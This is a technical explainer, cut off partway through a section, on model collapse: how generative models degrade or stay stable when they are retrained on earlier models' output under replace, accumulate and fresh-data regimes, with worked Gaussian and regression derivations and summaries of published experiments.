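# Stability of learning algorithms when model output replaces human training data

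## The training loop and how model output comes to replace human data

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data similar to the data it learned from. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, at first learned almost entirely from text people had written, including books, encyclopaedia articles, news, forum posts and code. Their training data now also includes model output, because people post chatbot text online and companies collect web pages again to train the next version. Some developers also generate training text with models on purpose. Researchers use the term self-consuming loop for a process in which successive models train on the output of earlier ones, and they call each round of training and sampling a generation.

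An error in one generation of a model can become training data for the next. Models in this loop can lose accuracy or variety over successive generations, which researchers call model collapse, or they can remain stable. In most of the theory, the outcome depends on the properties of the learning algorithm and on the human share, the fraction of the training set that people produced.

### What a generative model learns

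A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write this as

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. So a trained model is a probability distribution over texts. Human writing has a distribution too, at least as an idealisation: the frequencies with which people would produce each possible text. Training tries to bring the model's distribution close to the human one.

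The usual method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the parameters until the training text is as probable as the model can make it. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 sentences that begin "She opened the", and 700 go on with "door", 290 with "letter" and 10 with "piano". A model free to choose three probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ that add up to one will maximise

$$700\log a + 290\log b + 10\log c,$$

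and the answer is $a=0.70$, $b=0.29$, $c=0.01$, exactly the proportions in the data. A real network cannot set each probability separately. It has a limited number of parameters, and most of the contexts it will meet never occurred in training, so it has to generalise from similar ones. That is how it can write new sentences, and also one way it goes wrong.

Sampling means drawing from the distribution at random, token by token. In 100 continuations from the toy model, "piano" should appear about once, but the chance that it never appears is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If it doesn't appear, a second model trained only on those 100 sentences would have no evidence that anyone ever opens a piano. Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, described this to Communications of the ACM as a kind of forgetting, in which a rare case missing from one sample cannot appear in any later one.

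In practice, sampling is often less faithful than this. Developers may sharpen the probabilities (by lowering a setting called temperature) or exclude the least likely tokens, because the result reads better. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, call this "sampling bias". It improves the quality of the output but reduces its variety, and the next model learns from that output.

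### The loop in symbols

Write $P_0$ for the human distribution and $\mathcal{A}$ for the learning algorithm, the whole procedure that turns a dataset into a model. Let $D_t$ be the training set at generation $t$, starting from $n_0$ human examples in $D_0$. One turn of the loop is then

$$p_t = \mathcal{A}(D_t), \qquad S_{t+1} \sim p_t, \qquad D_{t+1} = \text{a combination of } D_t,\; S_{t+1} \text{ and } H_{t+1}.$$

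Here $p_t$ is the model of generation $t$, $S_{t+1}$ is a sample of $k$ synthetic examples from $p_t$, and $H_{t+1}$ is a batch of $m$ new human examples, if there are any.

The symbol $\mathcal{A}$ leaves open how each generation is initialized, and this choice will matter. Alemohammad and colleagues train every generation from scratch. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) start each generation from the parameters of the last, which amounts to repeatedly fine-tuning one model. This leaves each generation less room to drift from its predecessor.

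The data used for $P_0$ is also not always written by humans. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) ran the loop on language models using TinyStories as the "real" dataset, a collection of very simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, because the mathematics of the loop only requires human data to be a source that stays fixed while the models change. Experiments of this type cannot show whether human writing has some further advantage over a fixed set of machine-written stories.

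### Replace, accumulate, fresh data

Three rules for building $D_{t+1}$ cover most of the literature:

- Replace: $D_{t+1} = S_{t+1}$. The old data go, and the next model sees only its predecessor's output.
- Accumulate: $D_{t+1} = D_t \cup S_{t+1}$. Everything stays and synthetic data pile up on top.
- Fresh data: $D_{t+1} = D_t \cup S_{t+1} \cup H_{t+1}$. Everything stays, and people keep adding to it.

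Take 100 human examples at the start and 100 synthetic ones per round, and let the fresh-data regime also receive 50 new human examples per round. The human share then develops like this:

| Round | Replace | Accumulate | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| 1 | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| 2 | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
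| 3 | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 250 of 550 (45%) |
| 4 | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 300 of 700 (43%) |
| 5 | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 600 (17%) | 350 of 850 (41%) |

For the two regimes that keep old data, the share after $t$ rounds is

$$h_t = \frac{n_0 + tm}{n_0 + t(m+k)}.$$

With fresh data, the share of human data settles towards $m/(m+k)$, here one third. With $m=0$, it falls towards zero, even though all 100 human examples remain. The share and amount of human data can therefore change differently, so a theorem about one need not apply to the other.

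Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that much of the early alarm rested on the replace regime, although nobody deletes the internet's existing data after training a model. That seems right, but keeping data doesn't mean training on all of it. *Position* also describes a middle case, accumulate-subsample, in which the dataset grows while each model trains on only part of it. If the model in round 5 of the example could train on only 100 of the 600 accumulated examples, it would see about 17 human ones, the same share as under accumulate but fewer than the 100 it would see there.

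Other set-ups combine human and synthetic data differently. Bertrand and colleagues keep the original $n$ human examples in every round and replace only the synthetic part with a new batch of $\lambda n$ examples, so the human share stays at $1/(1+\lambda)$. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output (2023)* uses an expanding dataset in which each addition is 90% synthetic and 10% new human data. If every addition is as large as the original set, the human share falls to 25% after five rounds and approaches 10% in the long run.

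### How model output displaces human data

Model output enters training data most directly through web crawls, which collect machine-written text along with everything else published online. Some of this text is in Wikipedia's editions in small languages. MIT Technology Review (2025) audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and found machine translation in much of it. Volunteers on several African-language editions described the same problem. Wikipedia may be the largest online source of text for a language with few speakers, so a translation system can learn the language from earlier systems' mistakes. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that Google's researchers began watermarking the company's machine translations because they feared the translation model would train on its own output.

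Few texts carry such a mark. Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a dataset of how often people use each word, because web text now mixes human and model writing, and its data end in 2021 (*Why wordfreq will not be updated*). One company's model output can also become training data for another company's model. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs? (2025)* examines this loop across several developers' models.

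A model can also replace only the human labels in training data. In an example from Taori and Hashimoto, people upload their own photographs but let a model tag them. If the model tends to tag women doctors as nurses, the next model trains on real photographs with incorrect tags. Models can replace human ratings too. Developers adjust chatbots towards answers that people prefer, and people used to compare the answers themselves. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians (2025)* describes a now common substitute, "LLM-as-a-Judge", in which a language model judges the answers.

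Developers also make synthetic data deliberately. *It's All Training (2026)* reports that the company PleIAs built a training corpus called SYNTH from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. PleIAs used examples from a large commercial model to train two smaller models, one to write questions about each passage and the other to write answers with their reasoning. This process turned about 80 million tokens of seed text into almost 80 billion tokens of training text. PleIAs then trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on the corpus, with no separate stage of instruction training. It did this partly to have more control over its training data, since web text contains little explicit reasoning and some site owners now block scrapers.

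SYNTH shows why the human share of training data can be an awkward measure. People produced almost none of its tokens, but its factual questions and answers are based on passages that people wrote and checked. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis (2026)* therefore uses "synthetic" for anything an automated pipeline produced and states that the word does not mean fake.

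Human data can also dwindle because people publish less. For example, ten years ago a programmer with an obscure error message would have asked about it on a public forum, and the next crawl could have collected both her question and a stranger's answer. Now she asks a chatbot, and neither the question nor the answer is posted publicly. In the notation above, $m$ falls while $k$ stays the same. Unlike with the other routes, better filtering doesn't help, because even removing every synthetic page from a crawl would not recover forum threads that were never written.

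Much text now combines human and model writing. A person drafts and a model polishes, or the other way round, and *The Narcissus Hypothesis (2025)* predicts that the line between real, semi-synthetic and fully synthetic data will blur further. People also choose which chatbot answers to post, so even a page written entirely by a model can reflect some human judgement. The theory mostly treats every example as either human data or model output.

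### Why this is not ordinary distillation

Training on another model's output is an old and successful technique. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, usually a larger and better model, and often ends up stronger than it would have been without the teacher. If distillation works, why should the training loop be a problem?

The difference lies in how many imperfect copies stand between the data and the final model. Total variation distance, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for fully separable ones. By the triangle inequality,

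$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, p_t) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_0, p_0) + \mathrm{TV}(p_0, p_1) + \dots + \mathrm{TV}(p_{t-1}, p_t).$$

Suppose each link adds at most 0.02 to the distance from the human distribution. Distillation has two links, from human data to teacher and from teacher to student, so the student is at most 0.04 away. Under the replace regime, generation 10 is eleven links from the human data, so the bound is 0.22. These are upper bounds, and errors may partly cancel. But the bound under the replace regime keeps growing by 0.02 with each generation, while distillation ends after two links.

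Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) separated the two effects in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, using models that keep updating some of their weights while processing a long text. Each model wrote a passage, trained on it, wrote the next passage with the changed weights, and so on for about 128,000 tokens. At the smallest size, labelled 125 million parameters, the model's loss on human-written book passages rose by 3.01 nats compared with a control that discarded these updates. (A nat is a unit of log-probability; a rise of 3 means that the typical probability given to the correct next token shrinks about twentyfold.) When a frozen copy wrote all the passages and a separate model learned from them, the excess loss fell to 0.052 nats. This change removed over 98% of the excess loss both at this size and at 760 million parameters.

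After a short human-written opening, the learner still trained only on synthetic text, but it no longer influenced the text it would learn from next. The frozen model that wrote the text was no stronger than the learner, so this was not distillation in the usual sense. A single model adapting within one long stream is also quite different from a succession of models trained over years, so I would not apply the 98% figure to that setting. The result is still strong evidence that the closed loop does harm that synthetic text alone does not.

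Distillation becomes the training loop when student models generate the training data for later models. SYNTH alone is a short chain that ends with the PleIAs models. The chain would keep growing if their answers went into the next corpus and the models trained on that corpus produced the one after it.

### What stability can mean

Every fixed data source in these examples, whether Wikipedia passages or GPT-written children's stories, keeps some part of the training process stable. What exactly does human data stabilise, and what properties must a learner have to do without it?

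Both questions depend on what "stable" means, and the literature has three exact definitions. Taori and Hashimoto call a loop stable if its models keep reproducing the proportions in the human data, such as the ratio of doctors to nurses, to within a fixed error however long the loop runs. Bertrand and colleagues ask whether retraining brings a slightly wrong model back to where it should be. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, ask how much changing a single example in the original human dataset affects the output many generations later.

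A learner can have some of these properties and completely lack others. For example, a learner that printed the same sentence whatever its training data would not be affected by a change to any single example, and it would return to that sentence after every disturbance, but it would have lost everything else that people wrote.

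## What model collapse means and what happens with no human data

Under the replace regime, only the first training set contains human data. The simplest model for which the consequences can be worked out exactly is a Gaussian, or bell curve. Its two parameters are the mean $\mu$, which is the curve's centre, and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures its width. Training a Gaussian means computing these two numbers from $n$ examples, and the next training set consists of $n$ random draws from the fitted curve. A language model is far more complicated, but the Gaussian has the advantage that its only source of error is the finite sample size.

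### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Let generation $t$ have mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. Each of its draws is $x_j = \mu_t + \sigma_t z_j$, where the $z_j$ are independent draws from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The next generation then has

$$\mu_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j, \qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \mu_{t+1})^2.$$

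Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the estimate of the variance $\sigma^2$ unbiased, which means that it is right on average. Putting the draws into the second formula gives

$$\sigma_{t+1} = \sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{S}{n-1}},$$

where $S$ is distributed like a sum of $n-1$ squared standard draws (a chi-squared variable). The average of $S$ is $n-1$, so the average variance stays the same from one generation to the next. The average standard deviation does not. The square root is a concave function, so the average of a square root lies below the square root of the average, and here the shortfall has an exact value:

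$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}] = c_n\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t], \qquad c_n = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}\;\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n-1)/2)} < 1.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Each generation draws its sample independently, so after $t$ rounds the expected standard deviation is $c_n^t\,\sigma_0$. Bertrand and colleagues prove this decay and extend the result to Gaussians in many dimensions, with the square root of the covariance matrix in place of $\sigma$.

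| Sample size $n$ | Factor $c_n$ | Average $\sigma$ after 100 rounds | Median $\sigma$ after 100 rounds | Rounds until the average halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.973 | 6% | 0.3% | 25 |
| 100 | 0.9975 | 78% | 60% | 275 |
| 1,000 | 0.99975 | 97.5% | 95% | 2,770 |

With ten examples per round, almost all the variety is gone after 100 rounds, while with 1,000 examples per round, 100 rounds do little harm. With $n$ examples per round, the width halves in roughly $2.8n$ rounds, so a larger sample slows the decay in proportion but never stops it.

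The average variance stays at 100% even though the median run loses nearly all of its variance. Suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is exactly 1. But a run with one rise and one fall ends at $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of its starting variance, and after ten of each it is down to about 6%. A few runs happen to get many rises, and their variance grows large enough to keep the average at 100%.

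Sampling bias, the preference for typical output, speeds up the decay. In the Gaussian version by Alemohammad and colleagues, each generation samples from a Gaussian with variance $\lambda\sigma_t^2$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the standard deviation halves in about six generations even with an unlimited sample, compared with 275 generations for unbiased sampling with $n = 100$.

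A simple table of probabilities, such as the one for "She opened the", also loses its variety. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, treat this case as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Eventually one continuation fills the entire sample by chance, and then no other can return. The chance that a given continuation is the one that remains equals its original probability, so the toy model would end up producing only "door" in 70% of runs, only "letter" in 29% and only "piano" in 1%.

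### The centre drifts as well

The mean has its own problem. Each new mean is the old one plus a random error,

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{n}}\,Z_t,$$

with $Z_t$ another standard draw. No force pulls it back towards the human data, so it takes a random walk, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Curse of Recursion*, the preprint version of their work. The average variance is constant, so the expected squared error of the mean after $t$ rounds is $t\sigma_0^2/n$. For $n=100$, the typical error after 100 rounds is a whole original standard deviation.

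One can add both kinds of damage together with the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one curve into another. For two Gaussians it is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Its expected value in this loop is

$$\sigma_0^2\left[\frac{t}{n} + 2\,(1-c_n^t)\right].$$

The first term, from the mean, grows without limit, while the second, from the lost width, never exceeds 2. At $n=100$, the two terms are 1.0 and 0.45 after 100 rounds, and 10 and 1.84 after 1,000.

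These are averages over many runs, but in a single run the walk comes to a halt, because the size of each step depends on $\sigma_t$, which shrinks to zero. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that for $n \geq 3$ the width goes to zero with probability one and the mean settles at some finite value. When $n$ is large, however large, half of all runs settle more than about 0.8 original standard deviations from the true mean. A larger sample makes the steps smaller but the walk longer, and the two effects cancel.

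Without any new human data, one way to keep the error bounded is to draw more and more synthetic data. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, work this out for a Gaussian whose width is known, so that each generation estimates only the mean. If the width is 1 and generation $t$ draws $n_t$ examples, the expected squared error after many rounds is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \sum_{t\ge1} \frac{1}{n_t}.$$

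With a constant sample size, the sum is infinite. If the sample doubles every round, the sum is only $2/n$, twice the error of a model trained on the human data alone. However, starting from 100 examples, round 20 would need about 105 million. Slower growth also keeps the sum finite, as long as it is somewhat faster than linear. But if the estimator also has a bias in the same direction every generation, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. In an example where this bias is about as large as the random error, Xu and colleagues find that the sample has to grow faster than the square of the number of rounds.

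### Three sources of error

Finite samples are the only source of error in the Gaussian loop, because a Gaussian can represent its own output perfectly. Real networks have others, and Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources in total.

They use the term "statistical approximation error" for the effect of the finite sample. They regard it as the main error, and it disappears as the sample grows to infinity.

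Functional expressivity error arises when the model class is too limited to represent the data. For example, the data might form two narrow clusters, one around $-4$ and one around $+4$, each with variance 1. The single Gaussian that fits them best has mean 0 and variance 17, so it gives the highest density to values near 0, where there are almost no real data. This error is serious, but by itself it happens only once, because the second generation learns from data that are Gaussian and, with unlimited samples, reproduces the first generation exactly.

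Functional approximation error comes from imperfect training. The optimisation method may favour some solutions, or the training objective may not quite match what the developer wants. This error would remain even with infinite data and a model class that could represent the truth. Unlike error from the limits of the model class, it can recur in every round, and if it is always in the same direction, it acts like the bias in Xu and colleagues' example.

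The three interact in ways that are hard to predict. According to Shumailov and colleagues, a more expressive model may counteract the noise from the finite sample, or it may fit the noise and pass it on. In a small demonstration of the combined effect in their preprint, they repeatedly fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to 1,000 of its own samples. After 50 rounds the fit no longer resembled the original clusters, and by round 2,000 it had shrunk almost to a point.

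### The language model experiment

The experiment that made model collapse famous used OPT-125M, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the human data was a small, specialised corpus added after extensive earlier training. They measured perplexity on human-written test articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a value of 34 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

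The researchers cut the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for nine generations, in five separate runs.

In one version, each model trained for five passes over the data, with no original text in the training set. The article gives the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which must be the size of the increase, since the first model already scored 34. In the other version, each model trained for ten passes, and the training set in every round included a random 10% of the original data. The degradation was minor, with plotted perplexities of roughly 32 to 42, compared with roughly 35 to 60 without original data. This suggests that a little human data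 helps a lot, but the number of passes also changed, so the comparison cannot establish how much of the difference is due to the 10%.

Shumailov and colleagues used the first model, which was trained on real articles, to score how probable the text from later generations was. Later generations produced more and more text that the first model rated very probable, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about who designed English parish church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant passage on Perpendicular Revival architecture. Generation 5 gave a list of languages, and generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

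Repetition was so common that the researchers suspected it was causing the decline. They repeated the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases, and perplexity was double that of the original experiment. The penalty had pushed the models towards less suitable continuations, and later models learned from those.

The models generated text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the best one at the end. Unlike random sampling, it discards unlikely text even when the model has learned the right probabilities. Alemohammad and colleagues list the experiment among studies without sampling bias, but beam search has much the same effect as such bias. Some of the lost variety therefore probably came from the decoding method and would have occurred even with a perfect model.

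The other feature may instead have limited the deterioration. "No original data" describes only the training text. The prompts came from human articles, and the researchers used human validation text to choose the best model as the base for later generations. According to the preprint, fine-tuned models showed only early signs of collapse.

### The image generators

Alemohammad and colleagues ran the loop on images. They used StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, with FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs, and a diffusion model with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They measured Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images (lower is better); precision, the share of generated images that look like real ones; and recall, how much of the variety of real images the generated ones cover.

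When the models trained only on synthetic images and sampled without bias, FID rose and both precision and recall fell within five generations. Faint cross-hatched patterns on the generated faces, possibly a product of StyleGAN2's architecture, became stronger with each generation. The generated digits were illegible by generation 10, and their ten clusters, one for each digit, had drifted away from the real ones and merged.

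With sampling bias, precision rose and individual faces and digits stayed realistic, but recall fell faster than without it. Eventually, only one way of writing each digit remained. Someone checking the images one at a time would not have noticed this loss of variety.

Alemohammad and colleagues also kept the original photographs and trained on them together with a growing pool of synthetic faces. The same defects appeared, but more slowly. In a third set-up, each generation received new real data, and the error settled at a level that did not depend on the first model. In a Gaussian version with 100 new real and 900 synthetic examples per round, the final error was the same whether the first model had learned from 100 examples or 1,000. Modest amounts of synthetic data improved the result, since they carry information from real data that earlier generations used. Too much made it worse,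 and the amount that could be added before this happened was smaller when sampling bias was stronger.

### Eight definitions in 28 papers

So far "collapse" has meant four different things: a narrowing curve, a drifting mean, rising perplexity and merging digits. A training loop can have one without the others. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Many of the papers never stated a definition, and some switched between several.

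The definitions fall into three families, based on the loss on real data, the shape of the model's distribution, and the value of additional training data. Population risk, used in the first family, is the model's expected loss on the real distribution. The last two columns apply the definitions to a linear regression example from *Position*, in which each generation fits a line to data points whose labels are the previous fit's predictions plus new random noise.

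| Family | What counts as collapse | Regression, replace | Regression, accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on real data | A catastrophic rise in population risk | Yes | No |
| | Any rise in population risk over training on real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| | Population risk that grows without bound | Yes | No |
| Shape of the distribution | Variance that shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| | Modes (separate clusters, such as the ten digits) that vanish or merge | No | No |
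| | A tail that disappears | No | No |
| | Output that the real distribution does not contain | No | No |
| Value of more data | A change in the scaling law, the rate at which loss falls as data grow | Yes | Yes |

The regression never loses variety, because every generation adds noise of the same size to its labels. Its errors still grow without bound when new labels replace the old ones. If old labels accumulate instead, the loss stays bounded but above the first model's. Whether accumulation leads to collapse therefore depends on whether collapse is defined as any increase in loss or only as unbounded growth.

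The definitions also differ in how easily a loop can meet them. Almost any use of imperfect synthetic data will raise the loss slightly, so almost any loop that uses it meets the "any rise" definition. A "catastrophic" rise is harder to establish, because papers that use the word often don't state how large a rise would qualify.

### The same result under different definitions

*The Curse of Recursion* defines an early and a late form of collapse. In the early form, the model loses information about the tail. In the late form, it mixes up different modes and ends with a distribution that hardly resembles the original. The preprint proves that the expected distance between the Gaussian and the human data grows without bound. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this growth is neither form of collapse. As the formula above shows, the distance is unbounded only because the mean drifts, and the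 lost width contributes a limited amount. The preprint's conclusion about variety is correct because the tail does disappear in this loop, but the theorem about distance is not the evidence for it.

A larger disagreement concerns the OPT-125M perplexities, which rose at first, then fell somewhat and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that no collapse occurred if the word means unbounded loss, merged modes or a vanishing tail. Shumailov and colleagues had reported the result as collapse, partly because later generations of the model wrote text that the original would never have produced. It does count as collapse if the word means output outside the real distribution, or under the weakest standard, any rise in loss.

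Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on unbounded loss, although nine generations are too few to rule it out. Their conclusion about the tail is less convincing, because average perplexity depends mostly on common text and can stay level while rare text becomes less probable. The first model's scores showed that later generations concentrated on text to which it already assigned high probability. One would expect this from a thinning tail, but the use of beam search means that it isn't proof.

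When Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real face photographs and added synthetic ones, FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same result that accumulating data avoids collapse, because FID had stopped rising.

Alemohammad and colleagues formally define a loop as going wrong if the expected distance from the real distribution grows with each generation. A curve that levels off meets this definition only until it flattens. But the measurements cover only about six generations, and a generator with twice the original FID is clearly worse than the one it replaced. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) calls a loop mitigated if its error levels off above that of the first model, and reserves the full diagnosis for errors that grow without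 limit. This seems the most sensible way to describe the face results, though it leaves open how high a plateau a developer should accept.

### Collapse in a single run

All the definitions based on population risk have another problem when researchers average the risk over many imagined runs. Xu and colleagues demonstrate it with a Gaussian whose mean is known, so each generation estimates only the variance. They started from a variance of 1, used 100 samples per generation, and repeated the whole loop 10,000 times.

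The variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of the runs after 100 rounds, and in more than 70% after 500. Yet by round 500 the average squared error of the variance was above 12,000. This came from a few runs with very large variances, since a variance near zero is off by only 1. In the most extreme run, the variance exceeded 10,000. Squaring that and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives about 10,000, so this run alone accounts for most of the average. Someone who knew only the average would expect the variance to explode, although it shrinks in nearly every run.

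A developer trains one succession of models and never sees the average over thousands. Xu and colleagues therefore define collapse through the probability that a single run ends up far from the truth:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\,\lim_{T\to\infty}\,\Pr\left(\lVert\hat\theta_T - \theta^*\rVert \ge \delta\right) = 1 \quad \text{for some } \delta > 0.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true parameter vector, $\hat\theta_T$ is the estimate after $T$ rounds, and $n$ is the size of the original sample. The order of the limits matters. $T$ goes to infinity first, with $n$ fixed, and then $n$ goes to infinity. A Gaussian with a constant sample size collapses in this sense, because its width goes to zero for every $n$. If only the mean is unknown and the synthetic sample grows fast enough, the loop does not collapse.

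This definition fits the practical question better than an average does, but it still depends on what happens over infinitely many rounds. In the simulation with 100 samples, about nine runs in ten still had a variance above 0.05 after 100 rounds, yet that loop counts as collapsed under the definition. The definition also assumes that there are true parameters to compare with, as there are for a Gaussian. A neural network can produce the same distribution with many different parameter settings, and there may be no setting that reproduces human writing exactly, so for language models the comparison would have to use the distance between distributions of text.

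## How much human data keeps the loop stable

If a developer keeps the original human data and adds each new batch of model output to it, the error stays bounded in many versions of the loop, even though the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. The reason is easiest to see in linear regression.

### Regression with and without the old data

In the set-up of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, each example has an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a label $y = x\cdot w^* + \epsilon$, where $w^*$ is the true rule and $\epsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The human data are $T$ such examples, and the first model estimates $w^*$ from them by least squares. That model then labels the same $T$ inputs, with new noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from these labels.

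Let $X$ be the matrix of inputs and $E_i$ the noise in the labels of batch $i$. A least-squares fit to batch $i$ alone gives the rule behind its labels plus an error $e_i = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top E_i$. Under replacement, the $n$-th model is therefore

$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n = w^* + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n.$$

The errors are independent of each other and equally large on average. For standard Gaussian inputs, the matrix $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ averages to the identity divided by $T-d-1$ when $T \ge d+2$. Each error thus adds $\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$ to the expected test error, and $n$ rounds add $n$ times that amount.

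Under accumulation, the $n$-th model learns from $n$ batches with identical inputs, so it equals the average of $n$ separate fits. The first $n-1$ of these average to exactly $\hat w_{n-1}$, since that is how the previous model arose. The last one is $\hat w_{n-1} + e_n$. Hence

$$\hat w_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\hat w_{n-1} + e_n\right) = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}.$$

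The error from round $i$ now enters with weight $1/i$, and squaring turns this into $1/i^2$:

$$\text{test error} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

This agrees with the constants in the paper. The infinite sum is $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645. Its first term is the error of a model trained on the human data alone, so all the synthetic rounds together add at most 64.5% to that error.

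Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the benefit by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore consider a third regime, in which the $n$-th model trains on $nT$ examples that all come from the model before it. The table gives the test error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Model | Replace | Replace, with growing batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
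| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | infinite | infinite | 1.645 |

With growing batches, the errors add up as $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows logarithmically without bound, so increasing the dataset size helps but isn't enough to keep the loop stable. In the language model experiments on TinyStories, models trained on growing batches also got worse from round to round, though more slowly than with batches of constant size.

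The doubling at the second model was already known in statistics. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites a 2020 result by Awan and Cai that an estimate from synthetic data has twice the asymptotic variance of one from the real data.

### Slowing the drift or reversing it

In this regression, the old batches average to the previous model, including all its errors, so keeping them holds each new model close to its predecessor. The old human data therefore don't pull the new model back towards the truth. The error $e_1$ from the human sample keeps its full weight in every later model, and accumulation only makes each further step smaller.

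The error stays bounded even if the old data is all synthetic. If the developer deletes the human batch after the first round but keeps every synthetic batch, the same algebra gives a limit of $1 + \pi^2/6$, or about 2.64, times the first model's error, compared with 1.645 times when the human batch is kept.

Another measure is how many times models have copied the data. After 100 synthetic rounds under replacement, every training example is 100 copies away from human data. Under accumulation, each model learns from a pool that includes the early batches, so the average example is 4.2 copies away. This average grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

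The copy count matters when errors recur in the same direction. The $\pi^2/6$ bound assumes that errors are independent and average to zero. If every fit is also off by the same amount $b$, these biases add up to $b(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n)$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases. At the hundredth model, the total is $5.2b$, compared with $100b$ under replacement.

Human data can reverse the drift if they make up a constant share of each training set. With human share $h$, each round keeps a fraction $1-h$ of the old error and adds $b$, so the error settles at $b/h$, or $10b$ when the human share is 10%. Bertrand and colleagues prove a version of this result for neural networks. Accumulation shrinks the human share each round, yet its error would reach $10b$ only after about 12,000 rounds. It therefore gives a lower error than a constant 10% share over any realistic number of generations,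 but the dataset has to keep growing.

In experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the loss under accumulation stayed level or fell for four small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. The loss of a diffusion model for the shapes of drug molecules stayed roughly constant over eight rounds. But the error kept rising under accumulation for variational autoencoders (a type of image generator) trained on celebrity faces, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. A recurring bias would produce such a slow rise, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not determine the cause.

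### Three regimes, and a fixed training budget

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested accumulation in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. The first is the repeatedly fitted Gaussian. If each round adds $n$ samples and the model trains on all of them, the average variance and the squared error of the mean converge to

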